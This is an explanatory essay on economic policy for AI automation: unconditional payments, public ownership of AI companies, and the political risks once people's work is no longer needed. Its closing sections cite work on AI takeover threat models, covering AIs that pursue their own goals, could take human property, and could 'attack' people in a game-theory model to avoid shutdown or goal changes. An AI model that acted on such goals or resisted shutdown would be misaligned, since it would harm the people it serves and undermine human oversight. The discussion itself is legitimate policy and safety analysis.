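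In one model, people weigh the pay and other benefits of a job against the free time they give up. Suppose two people each earn $40,000 a year and value the time they would gain by quitting at $15,000. The first gets nothing from the job except pay, and would be just as well off with no job and a payment of $25,000. The second also values the job's company and purpose at $30,000, so they would need $55,000, and would want to keep working even without pay. No payment would fully compensate some people for losing their jobs.

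Korinek and Juelfs suspect that most people are like the first, because Gallup finds that about 65 percent of American employees are not engaged in their work. This is weak evidence, because the refugees were better off for having a job even though counting what their neighbors were doing is hardly engaging.

People who value work for its own sake can keep doing it while they receive an unconditional payment. Korinek and Juelfs therefore see a reason to encourage work only if it has benefits that people overlook or that go to others. In simplified form, the right subsidy is

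subsidy = benefit to others + benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects

Suppose the routine and company of a day's work are worth $20 to a lonely person who expects them to be worth only $12. If the work also benefits others by $5, perhaps because communities hold together better when people meet at work, the subsidy should be $13 a day, which is the $8 the person overlooks plus the $5 benefit to others. If the person judges the benefit correctly and others gain nothing, the subsidy should be zero. It can also be negative, meaning a tax, because commuters slow one another down and some people work long hours to get ahead of their colleagues when they would be happier at home.

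Korinek and Lockwood apply the same test to support after automation. Unless it is met, they argue, people are best off if the support they receive doesn't depend on whether they work. Other economists want to keep some requirement. Daniel Susskind, for example, has proposed a "conditional basic income" for people who contribute to their community, though not necessarily through a paid job. By Korinek and Juelfs's reasoning, the case for his proposal depends on how much the rest of society gains when recipients contribute.

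The two trials suggest that people recognize the benefits of work once they have experienced them. More than half of the refugees gave up money to keep working, and nobody in Marienthal turned down a job offer. Offering work was enough, so these results support a job guarantee more than a work requirement. But the refugees chose after eight weeks of work, and in Marienthal the training was compulsory even though the jobs were not. Someone who has never worked may not know what they would miss. That could justify requiring young people to try work or service for a few months, but not making their income depend on it for life.

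A work requirement would also keep the wrong people at work. Korinek and Juelfs find that as machines make a country richer, the first people to stop working should be those who produce little and enjoy their work least, because they and everyone else lose the least when they quit. Welfare systems that require work put the most pressure on these people to work. An unconditional payment would let them refuse unpleasant jobs, and employers who still needed workers would have to offer better conditions.

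### Finding other purposes

Social Europe's *‘Post-work’ visions for 2030* (2022) contrasts Marx and Keynes's dream of a society beyond work with a "populist nightmare of worklessness". Korinek and Juelfs lean toward the first view. They conjecture that in the long run people would find better sources of social connections and political stability than jobs.

Retired people are the best evidence that people can be satisfied without a job. Millions of them are no less satisfied than when they worked. Most of them, though, can look back on a career, and their neighbors regard their leisure as earned. A 25-year-old who had never worked would have neither advantage while most other adults still had jobs. If hardly anyone had a job, the comparison with others would hurt less, but fewer people would have workmates to make friends with or a reason to get up at a particular time.

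Schools already give pupils, who earn nothing, most of the benefits Jahoda listed, including a timetable, company, tasks and recognition for doing them well. Governments make attendance compulsory partly because children underestimate what they gain from it and partly because everyone else benefits too. Korinek and Juelfs accept the same two reasons for encouraging work. Adults could get many of these benefits from sports clubs, choirs, religious congregations or further study, and some already do. The hardest benefit to replace would be the standing that the Rohingya men gained by earning money for their families, since that depended on their families needing the money.

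## Giving everyone a share of the capital

Shareholders receive an income without working for it. If machines came to generate most of a country's income, the government could make everyone a part owner of the machines instead of taxing the owners and sending out cash. Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and several AI companies all supported some version of this in 2026, but disagreed about how large the public's share should be and who should control it.

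### Who controls the shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main designs by how much control they give citizens. A UBI gives the least, because people can influence companies only by voting for governments that tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, also lets the state act as a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives each person income-producing assets of their own, sometimes with limits on selling them. In the most extreme design, each citizen also gets a device that can direct, stop or destroy the equipment they own.

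| | Sovereign wealth fund | Universal basic capital | Capital with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes the shares | The fund's managers | Each citizen, if the shares carry votes | Each citizen, who can also stop the equipment |
| Who receives the income | The state, which pays dividends or funds services | Each citizen | Each citizen |
| Can citizens sell? | No | Yes, unless the law limits it | Yes, unless the law limits it |
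| If the company moves abroad | The fund keeps its shares | Citizens keep their shares | Citizens keep their shares, and the switch if it works from a distance |

If the public owns shares in a company, it still owns them when the company moves abroad. This is an advantage over a UBI that depends on taxing companies at home, since a company that moves may escape the tax. But investors could start a new company abroad in which the public owns nothing. A foreign government could also refuse to hand over the income from the public's shares, much as Western governments froze about $300 billion that belonged to Russia's central bank in 2022.

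Owning shares directly does not always give people more influence. If 340 million Americans each held an equal part of a company, few would study its accounts before voting. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund with one large block of shares might give citizens more say. Owners could also be given kill switches, so that a tenth of them could stop a tenth of the machines, much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that building kill switches into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. For example, a hacker might stop all the machines.

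People who receive cash can already choose whether to invest it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might still hand out capital instead. People may save too little or invest badly because they are used to being able to earn more later. Concentrated ownership may give the richest owners too much political influence, and nobody considers that effect when deciding how many shares to buy. A large fund may also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, or invest in private companies that they can't.

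Russia's experience supports the first reason. In 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply for cash or put them in funds that failed, and a small group of buyers gained control of valuable firms. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling to pay for an operation. The argument about cost is weaker for listed companies, since an ordinary saver can hold an index fund for a fee of about 0.03 percent a year, roughly what Norway's huge fund spends on management.

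### Alaska and Norway

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund paid residents $1,000 each in 2025. The legislature decides each year how much of the available money to pay residents, and in 2025 it spent more than four fifths on public services.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, pays citizens nothing directly. It invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Each year the government spends roughly the fund's expected return, about 3 percent of its value, which covers about a quarter of the national budget. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico also use their funds mainly for public services, in their case education.

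The table compares the two funds with the one Sanders wants to create. The figures for Alaska's fund and Sanders's come from the summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $89 billion | About $2.1 trillion (end of 2025) | $7 trillion |
| Value per resident | $120,000 | $375,000 | $20,600 |
| Share of value available each year | 5% | 3% | 5% |
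| Amount per resident | $6,000 | $11,250 | $1,030 |

Norway's fund could pay a family of four $45,000 a year, but the government would then have to find other money for the quarter of public spending that the fund now covers. Norway needed three decades of oil revenue and good investment returns to build the fund. Alaska's fund could not come close to replacing a wage even if the state paid out every available dollar.

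### What a dividend would amount to

Suppose the largest American AI companies are worth $10 trillion and the public owns half of them. If they pay out 5 percent of their value annually, the public receives $250 billion each year, or about $735 per American. The companies would have to grow a great deal before anyone could live on the payments. The table uses today's prices and population.

| Value of the companies | Yearly payment per person, 50% stake | Yearly payment per person, 5% stake | Years to reach this value at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
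|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $735 | $74 | 0 | 0 |
| $50 trillion | $3,680 | $368 | 17 | 6 |
| $163 trillion | $12,000 | $1,200 | 29 | 11 |
| $340 trillion | $25,000 | $2,500 | 37 | 13 |

To pay out 5 percent of $163 trillion, the companies would have to earn more than $8 trillion a year, about a quarter of what the United States now produces. That could happen if AI companies took over much of today's economy or if the economy became many times larger. In either case, the payments would arrive long after the first workers had lost their jobs.

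The companies would also need to pay out far more cash than they do now. The largest American technology companies have typically paid annual dividends of less than 1 percent of their value. A fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but selling a twentieth of its shares every year would shrink a 50 percent stake to 30 percent after ten years and 18 percent after twenty.

### Sanders's 50 percent

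Sanders's bill, introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time tax on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies would pay in shares, 90 days after the bill became law or after they reached the threshold. Thomson Reuters quotes Sanders as calling the stock "far more valuable" than the profits. Many AI companies have little profit to tax. 凤凰网 makes the same objection to the "AI dividend" proposed by Kim Yong-beom, a former South Korean presidential adviser, which would be funded by extra tax revenue from the AI boom. Payment in shares also avoids the need to value private companies.

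A seven-person commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list drawn up by Congress, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The fund would pass 5 percent of its value to the Treasury each year for direct payments, health care, education and housing. Citizens could not sell their part of the fund.

If the fund benefited everyone equally, each American's part would be worth about $20,600. Someone who owned $10,000 worth of the affected shares, perhaps in a retirement account, would lose $5,000 but still gain overall. Only people with more than about $41,000 in these companies would lose overall, as long as the tax did not reduce the companies' total value.

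That condition may not hold, because the tax would also apply to companies that reach the threshold later. Suppose investors can put $100 million into a startup they expect to be worth $150 million. If the government takes half the shares, they will be left with $75 million, so they won't invest. A company with $199 million in sales would also have a strong reason to stop growing. A tax on existing companies alone would do less damage, provided investors believed the government would never repeat it.

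Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News warn that companies would move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved if people in the United States continued to manage it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. But it would not stop founders from starting new companies in other countries.

The bill would also give companies that run both AI and other businesses 90 days to separate them. This would be very hard for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still lose half of any drop in the companies' value, and the payments would shrink.

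Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass under the Republicans. But some Republicans like the general idea. Moran (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits*, notes that Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national sovereign wealth fund. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President Vance said Trump wants Americans to have a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution", giving people assets in advance, over giving them cash.

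### What the AI companies offer

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced on October 18 that the company would put 5 percent of its shares into a fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. A tenfold increase in value would allow a total stake of 15 percent if each rise is measured from the level the last one reached, or 41 percent if each is measured from the original baseline. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", and the company gives workers harmed by AI as one example.

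Three days later, stockholders had not approved the plan, and Anthropic had not announced who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic says earlier pledges and the new fund would together commit about 20 percent of its shares to public benefit.

At the price of Anthropic's share sale in November, 5 percent of the company was worth about $75 billion. The fund would be very large for a charity, but if it spent a twentieth of that each year, it could pay every American only $11 a year, or $250 to each of the 15 million people who Goldman forecasts could lose their jobs.

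The fund would also give the public no control. Anthropic would own it entirely and decide how to spend the money. Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund probably could not vote its shares. Anthropic says the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes a "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI proposed in a policy paper on April 6. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* points out that the paper leaves open where the initial money would come from.

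Altman had suggested an answer in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He proposed taxing large companies at 2.5 percent of their market value each year and letting them pay in shares. If a fund kept all those shares, it would own about 40 percent of each company after 20 years and half after 27. Investors would find this easier to plan for than losing half their ownership at once, but over time they would give up just as much. Altman proposed distributing the money and shares to adults every year, which is closer to universal basic capital than to a fund like Norway's.

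More recently, Altman has said he would like people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" (quoted in Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). 凤凰网 notes that he has not explained whether his "universal basic compute" would give people a transferable credit or another kind of claim. The kind of claim would matter if the price of compute fell. Suppose a person's allotment sells for $1,000 and the price of compute then falls by 90%. A fixed amount of compute would sell for $100, but a fixed percentage of all capacity would still sell for $1,000 if total capacity had grown tenfold. Either way, people would be entitled to use the machines but would have no vote in the company that runs them.

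Hours after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk said he would give every American child one share of SpaceX. A single share would not provide an income, but a child who kept it for decades could profit if the company did well.

### Accounts for children and a British fund

The United States already has a small program of universal basic capital. Under a law from July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for every American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money must be invested in funds that track American share indexes, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

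At a return of 7 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. At 30 percent, it would grow to $112,000. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. At 7 percent, a child whose parents added the full amount every year would have about $170,000 more. The accounts give every child something, but children with rich parents will benefit most. Index fund managers usually vote the shares, so the accounts provide income without much control. They also don't help a graduate who cannot find a first job in 2026.

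British Labour MP Liam Byrne wants the public to receive a share of AI businesses in return for help that only the state can give. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would expand the government's existing Sovereign AI Fund. The new fund would take part of the gains whenever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets helped create private value.

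Electricity is the clearest case. In July, Britain's energy regulator said 315 more data center projects had applied for connections to the grid, and some companies face a wait until 2033. Suppose an earlier connection is worth £100 million to a company. The government could ask for up to £100 million in shares, and the company would still have a reason to build. This would be a tax on economic rent, so it would do much less harm than a levy on every successful firm. It would also raise less, because Britain can charge only for what it provides, and a data center is often just one part of an American company's business.

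Byrne also hopes that a public stake would make people more willing to accept AI. In a May poll by King's College London, 65 percent of the British public expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 percent thought that society would share them fairly. Anthropic describes another British proposal, an "AI Bond" that would finance investment in AI and spread the returns beyond the few cities where researchers work.

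### Paying people in other countries

None of these government plans would pay people abroad. Sanders argues that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity", but his fund would benefit only Americans. If it divided its first $350 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $43. Foreign shareholders would also lose half their shares in the companies. Norway's fund, which owns shares in large American technology companies, would be among the biggest losers.

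A windfall clause is meant to share wealth more widely. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. If a company promised a fifth of any yearly profit above $1 trillion and then earned $2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion. That would be enough to give everyone in the world about $24 or the poorest billion people $200 each.

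A company loses little by making such a promise while profits on that scale seem unlikely, but it has a strong reason to get out of the promise if they arrive. In 2019, for example, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. The company dropped the cap when it reorganized in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares instead. The nonprofit may have got a good price, but the people who might have benefited from the original promise had no vote on the change. A binding contract with an outside trustee would be harder to undo.

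Companies could also pay people directly in any country where they do business. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* warns that being a platform's customer might then matter more than being a citizen, and that poorer countries could come to depend on foreign AI providers.

### What could go wrong with the shares

Share prices can fall quickly. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). If the public's $5 trillion stake in the earlier example fell by as much, a 5 percent payment would drop from $735 to $551. Alaska softens such drops by basing payments on its fund's average value over five years. Under that rule, the payment would be about $700 if the stake had held its old value for the previous four years.

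A good argument for tolerating some of this risk is that AI shares should do best if AI replaces a great deal of human work, which is also when people would most need the income. If AI does less than expected, the shares will fall, but more people will still have wages. This insurance fails if competition makes AI so cheap that its makers earn little, while it still replaces workers. A fund that owned shares in the whole economy would be safer, because it would also own part of the companies that saved money by using cheap AI.

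A company can also shrink the public's stake by issuing new shares. Suppose the public owns 50 of a company's 100 shares. If the company gives 25 new shares to its employees, the public's stake falls to 40 percent. If it instead sells the new shares at a fair price, the public's stake keeps its value because the company now has more cash, but the public's share of the votes still falls from half to 40 percent.

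The government may run the companies badly, or find it harder to regulate them. Sanders's commission would have to promote both workers' welfare and the fund's financial health. If a company wanted to replace 20,000 employees with AI, the workers' welfare would be a reason to block the plan, and the fund's financial health would be a reason to allow it. A safety rule that reduced the companies' value by a tenth would also reduce every voter's payment by a tenth.

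One solution is for the government to use its votes sparingly. When the US government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it agreed to vote with the board on most questions. Norway's fund limits its influence by holding small stakes in thousands of companies, but politicians have still intervened in how it invests. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules that could require the fund to sell shares, partly because they might have forced it to sell its stakes in large technology companies. A fund that rarely votes is less likely to harm the companies, but it also gives up much of the control that is supposed to make shares better than cash.

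A state that buys shares rather than taking them can also start too late. At returns of 30 percent a year, if it waited five years to invest, it would have almost three quarters less after ten years than if it had invested the same sum at the start. Buying early does not guarantee such returns, because investors bid up a share as soon as they expect it to do well. The strongest reason to start early is that a country that owns nothing when wages fall would have no investment income to replace them.

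### Shares or cash

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) compares eleven policies by how much say they give people, how well they protect living standards, how feasible they are, and whether they would work in different economic futures. Jacobs and Imas published it in July, and it is now on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the institute's essays give their authors' views, not Google's.

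Forms of public ownership that do well on some of these criteria do worse on others. A 50 percent stake in AI companies would give people more say over them than cash would, but it would be much harder to get through Congress and would pay little if those companies failed. A fund that gradually bought shares in the whole market would be more feasible, and it would be useful even if most people kept their jobs, but it would give citizens less influence over AI.

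A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures for labor, welfare and taxation, under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labor. It recommends starting with a negative income tax, which gives people with low incomes a payment that shrinks as they earn more, and adding targeted industrial policy. Automated agents assessed the measures, so the ranking reflects reasoned judgments, not evidence from places that tried the policies.

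The recommendation makes sense for the first years of a transition, because a government can send cash as soon as it has the money, while a fund needs time to grow. Even Alaska, with few residents and a great deal of oil, took five years after its first deposit in 1977 to pay a dividend. A government could also do both by putting part of its tax revenue into shares each year and paying people from the rest.

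## What would keep the support in place

A basic income, a pension or a public stake in AI companies lasts only if people in power continue to honor it. In a democracy, voters can demand that they do. Governments have also had their own reasons to listen to voters, because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Full automation would remove those reasons. If people still controlled the machines, the rulers and owners among them could stop supporting everyone else. Rulers and owners could lose their property too if AI systems pursued their own goals.

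### Why rulers have needed people

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of democracy by the elite's inability to make believable promises. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can threaten revolution only occasionally, for example after a lost war. The elite could promise money in return for peace, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in one year out of ten, and the elite offers each of them $1,000 a year. They expect to be paid only in the dangerous years, so the offer is worth about $100 a year to them. The vote is a better offer because voters can set taxes in quiet years too.

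Industry made the threat larger by gathering workers in towns, where they could organize and strike. Trammell and Patel describe the resulting worry that people will lose their political power once AI takes away their economic power. In the food economy of growers and drivers, if everyone went on strike, output would fall by a third with 1,000 units of compute, but by only half a percent with 100,000.

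In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organizations' hold on power. Suppose a year of school costs the state $15,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime taxes by $20,000. Even a selfish government would pay for it. If machines do all the work, the same year of school still costs $15,000 but brings in no extra tax. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to hire them. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

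They also cite research on how weapons have shifted power. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated Bronze Age battlefields. Iron was common enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. Robot armies could reverse that change. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that autonomous weapons could obey a single person, and that AI workers could make strikes against a coup useless. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders, as in Moscow in August 1991, when a coup collapsed after elite troops would not storm the parliament building.

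The need for workers and soldiers doesn't explain every democracy. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most Indians were poor farmers who could not have stopped the economy by striking. Drago and Laine accept that ideas and growing wealth also improved people's lives, and that institutions can resist incentives for a long time. A democracy that no longer needed its citizens' work could survive, but it would have lost one of its supports.

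### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control even if nobody seized power and no AI rebelled. They discuss the economy, culture and the state separately.

In the economy, companies replace workers and later managers with AI. As people's share of spending falls, firms have less reason to make what people want. In culture, people have so far written the stories and arguments that other people adopt, and ideas that ruined their followers tended to spread less. If AI systems produced most of the culture and consumed much of it, ideas could spread without benefiting people. In government, a state that collects its revenue from AI companies and uses AI as officials and police can ignore its citizens. Laws might also become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI's help.

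Each loss makes the others harder to resist. AI companies could spend their profits on political campaigns, the campaigns could change what voters believe about AI, and the voters could then approve rules that raise the profits further.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People would stop earning wages, but some of them would still own capital, and superhuman AI could invest it for them. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but it gives little reassurance about people who own nothing, since the paper expects only a small fraction of people to own the assets.

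Competition between countries could add to the pressure. Drago and Laine expect a country that taxes AI companies to pay for a basic income to fall behind those that don't. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, says a country that held back could end up with rivals a hundred or a thousand times its size. But a moderate tax would create a smaller gap. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 percent a year while a tax holds the other to 27 percent, the first will be 1.6 times as large as the second after 20 years. The second will have grown 119-fold, so its people would live well, though the gap might still be a military concern.

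### Countries that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource instead of from taxing its people's work. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, according to Drago and Laine. They expect taxes on AI companies to play the same role in an automated country. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and Drago and Laine would take a steep rise as a sign that the curse is taking hold. A rise is a poor warning sign on its own, because it would also occur in a country that responded to automation by taxing capital to support its citizens.

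In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner summarize two decades of researchers' claims that states with oil are more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly. The evidence is better for oil than for other minerals. Oil helps authoritarian governments survive, increases some kinds of corruption, and makes violent conflict more likely in poor and middle-income countries. Governments that depend on oil revenue are also more likely to imprison, torture or kill their own citizens.

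Oil may not cause all of this. A country with a bad government may come to depend on oil because nothing else in its economy works. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over long periods instead of comparing countries at one time. They found that growing dependence on resources did not make a country less democratic. This seems right for the years from 1800 to the 1970s. During the 1970s, oil became far more valuable, and governments in developing countries took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. Since about 1980, oil wealth has hindered transitions to democracy.

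Two oil states with similar resources can treat their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then kept its ruler for decades.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
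| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

Equatorial Guinea began pumping large amounts of oil only in the 1990s, so it had less time than Oman to spend the money. But the president's small circle kept most of it, while Oman built clinics and schools.

Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers were generous because they feared being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s the rulers faced an armed left-wing rebellion, and they used public services to win over people who might have joined it. Eibl and Hertog also compared other oil states that faced such threats with combinations of similar states that did not, and found that movements seeking to overthrow the whole system pushed oil-rich rulers to spend more on welfare. The other Gulf monarchies fit this pattern, since they had left-wing opponents, some supported by neighboring governments, and could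 not easily defend themselves without foreign help.

Citizens of the Gulf states are the closest existing example of people living well in a country that does not need their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up more than four fifths of the population and do most of the work, while many citizens hold comfortable government jobs. The foreigners get few of the benefits, however useful their work is. Citizens' benefits also depend on the ruler. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent VAT in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without asking voters.

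Drago and Laine don't expect the threat of revolt to make rulers support people in the age of AI. A ruler who pays people because they might revolt can return to repression when the danger passes, which is the problem Acemoglu and Robinson describe. With AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, a revolt might never become dangerous enough for a ruler to pay people to prevent it.

Norway did better because it was already a strong democracy, with stable elections, honest officials and working courts long before it found oil in 1969. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies did not. *It's the rents, stupid!* traces the harm from oil to patronage and to people competing for a share of the money instead of producing something. Impartial institutions limit both, but they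 depend on who holds power, so a country can't count on getting the same results just by copying Norway's laws.

How much a government shares may also matter. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away oil money can prevent conflict if the share is large but trigger it if the share is small. Paying people directly prevents conflict better than paying local governments. A small AI dividend could therefore be a risky compromise, at least in a country where groups already fight over who gets the money.

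For today's rich democracies, Norway is a better guide than Equatorial Guinea, because they too would have working institutions before the new money arrived. Most of the research shows that oil keeps dictators in power, but it gives much less reason to think that oil destroys established democracies. The comparison with Norway is limited, though, because no oil state has yet been able to do without its people entirely. Norway's government still raises most of its revenue outside the oil industry, and its soldiers and officials are Norwegians.

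### Support after people have lost their bargaining power

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already supports the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose work has little market value. Recipients don't need the power to enforce these payments, because taxpayers enforce them on one another. If one rich person evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make that person pay, and the others keep paying because the courts would do the same to them if they stopped.

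Suppose ten owners hold all the machines and each pays for a tenth of everyone else's income. If one stops paying, the other nine can force that owner to resume, but if six stop together, the other four may be unable to make them pay. Trammell and Ho admit that a shock or a new bargain among the rich could upset the arrangement, and see this as a reason to want a firmer guarantee. Today's pensioners have a firmer guarantee because they vote, and so do the millions of workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Under full automation, both groups would have lost their bargaining power.

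Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies. That reason disappears when machines do both. Voters also tend to think inherited fortunes are less deserved than high pay, so they may be more willing to tax them. This answers the objection that support would be too expensive or unfair, but it doesn't explain why democracy would last.

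Trammell and Patel rely on a different source of power to keep the support in place. People can have a say because their work is needed or because they are able to destroy things. Advanced technology may give more people the power to destroy even as it removes the power that comes from work. Trammell and Patel hope that societies could find a safe form of destructive power, strong enough to win people a say but too weak to devastate the world. They compare this with how people who no longer got exercise from physical work went to the gym instead of returning to the fields. The kill switches described earlier would be one example.

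Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful, by building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them and by giving everyone AI that they control themselves. They also want more democratic institutions and better defenses against catastrophes, so that fear of catastrophes does not become an excuse for concentrating power. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to steer technology so that production needs people forever, because full automation, if it is possible, will be too profitable. AI that helps workers could still give people time, which is valuable if they use it to secure their position in other ways.

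Kulveit replied to Trammell and Patel's essay, among others, in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). Economists usually take property rights as given, but a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company. It holds only while the state has the force, information and will to uphold it. According to Mowshowitz, Kulveit expects people's share of capital and of the capacity for violence to fall toward zero. Their threats would then stop working, and they would also lose control of the state. A kill switch protects its owner only until someone with better AI disables it.

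Votes might not protect people either, if AI can change what voters want. A country could keep holding fair elections while the owners of its AI systems decided what voters believed. Kulveit compares people among much more capable machines to a five-year-old among adults. Parents can change a child's wishes by force or trickery, but often they only need to explain the consequences or show the child something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence, and Kulveit suggests that adults might one day need similar protection.

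While people still control AI, continued support depends mainly on who can give orders to the machines that enforce the law. Support can continue even when nobody needs the people who receive it, provided an elected government commands the machines and courts can stop that government. No fund or constitutional right is safe if a president or a company can command them alone. Requiring several people to approve military orders, and building AI systems that refuse illegal ones, would do more to protect a basic income than adding another clause to the law that created it.

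Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning also suggests acting while people still have bargaining power. Workers won lasting rights when rulers feared them. In late 2026 employers and governments still need most people's work, so people can still bargain for votes, shares and limits on military AI. These will be harder to get once machines do that work.

### Would AIs respect human property?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people could still live on their investments even if AI systems had goals of their own and nobody could reliably make them obey. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by software copies of human brains, in which ordinary people are like today's retirees. Americans aged 70 and over hold roughly 30 percent of household wealth and could not defend it by force, yet the young don't band together to take it. The same laws protect everyone's savings, so robbing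 one group would make everyone else's property less secure. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he applied similar reasoning to robots and argued that people should care more about whether robots obey shared laws than about whether they share human values.

Hanson's argument depends on whether AIs could rob people without endangering their own property. Judging by history, a group often can. White settlers in America took land from Native Americans while upholding strict property rights among themselves. AIs could easily make a similar distinction between themselves and humans. Young people also have reasons not to rob the old that would not apply to AIs, since they love their parents and will one day be old themselves.

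The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AIs a reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals would start out in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. For people, attacking would mean shutting the AIs down or changing their goals. In the example below, the first number in each pair is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AIs.

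| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs keep the peace, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AIs attack, people get 1 by fighting back and 0 by not fighting back. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither attacked.

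Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Laws against cruelty, like those that protect animals, would not be enough, because they give neither side anything to gain from the other. With contracts, both could profit from years of trade that a war would end. Suppose peace without trade is worth 3 to each side, and a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker. If trade adds 2, peace is worth 5, more than the attack. Each side still has to trust the other, because attacking remains the better choice for anyone who expects an attack.

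Legal rights prevent an attack only while trade with people is worth enough to the AIs. If the value of trade to them falls to 0.5, their payoff from peace is 3.5 and they again do better by attacking. As AIs became more capable, human work would be worth less to them and an attack would be more likely to succeed. Legal rights could therefore make people safer in the early years, when AIs still needed human workers, factories and power plants, without making people safe afterwards.

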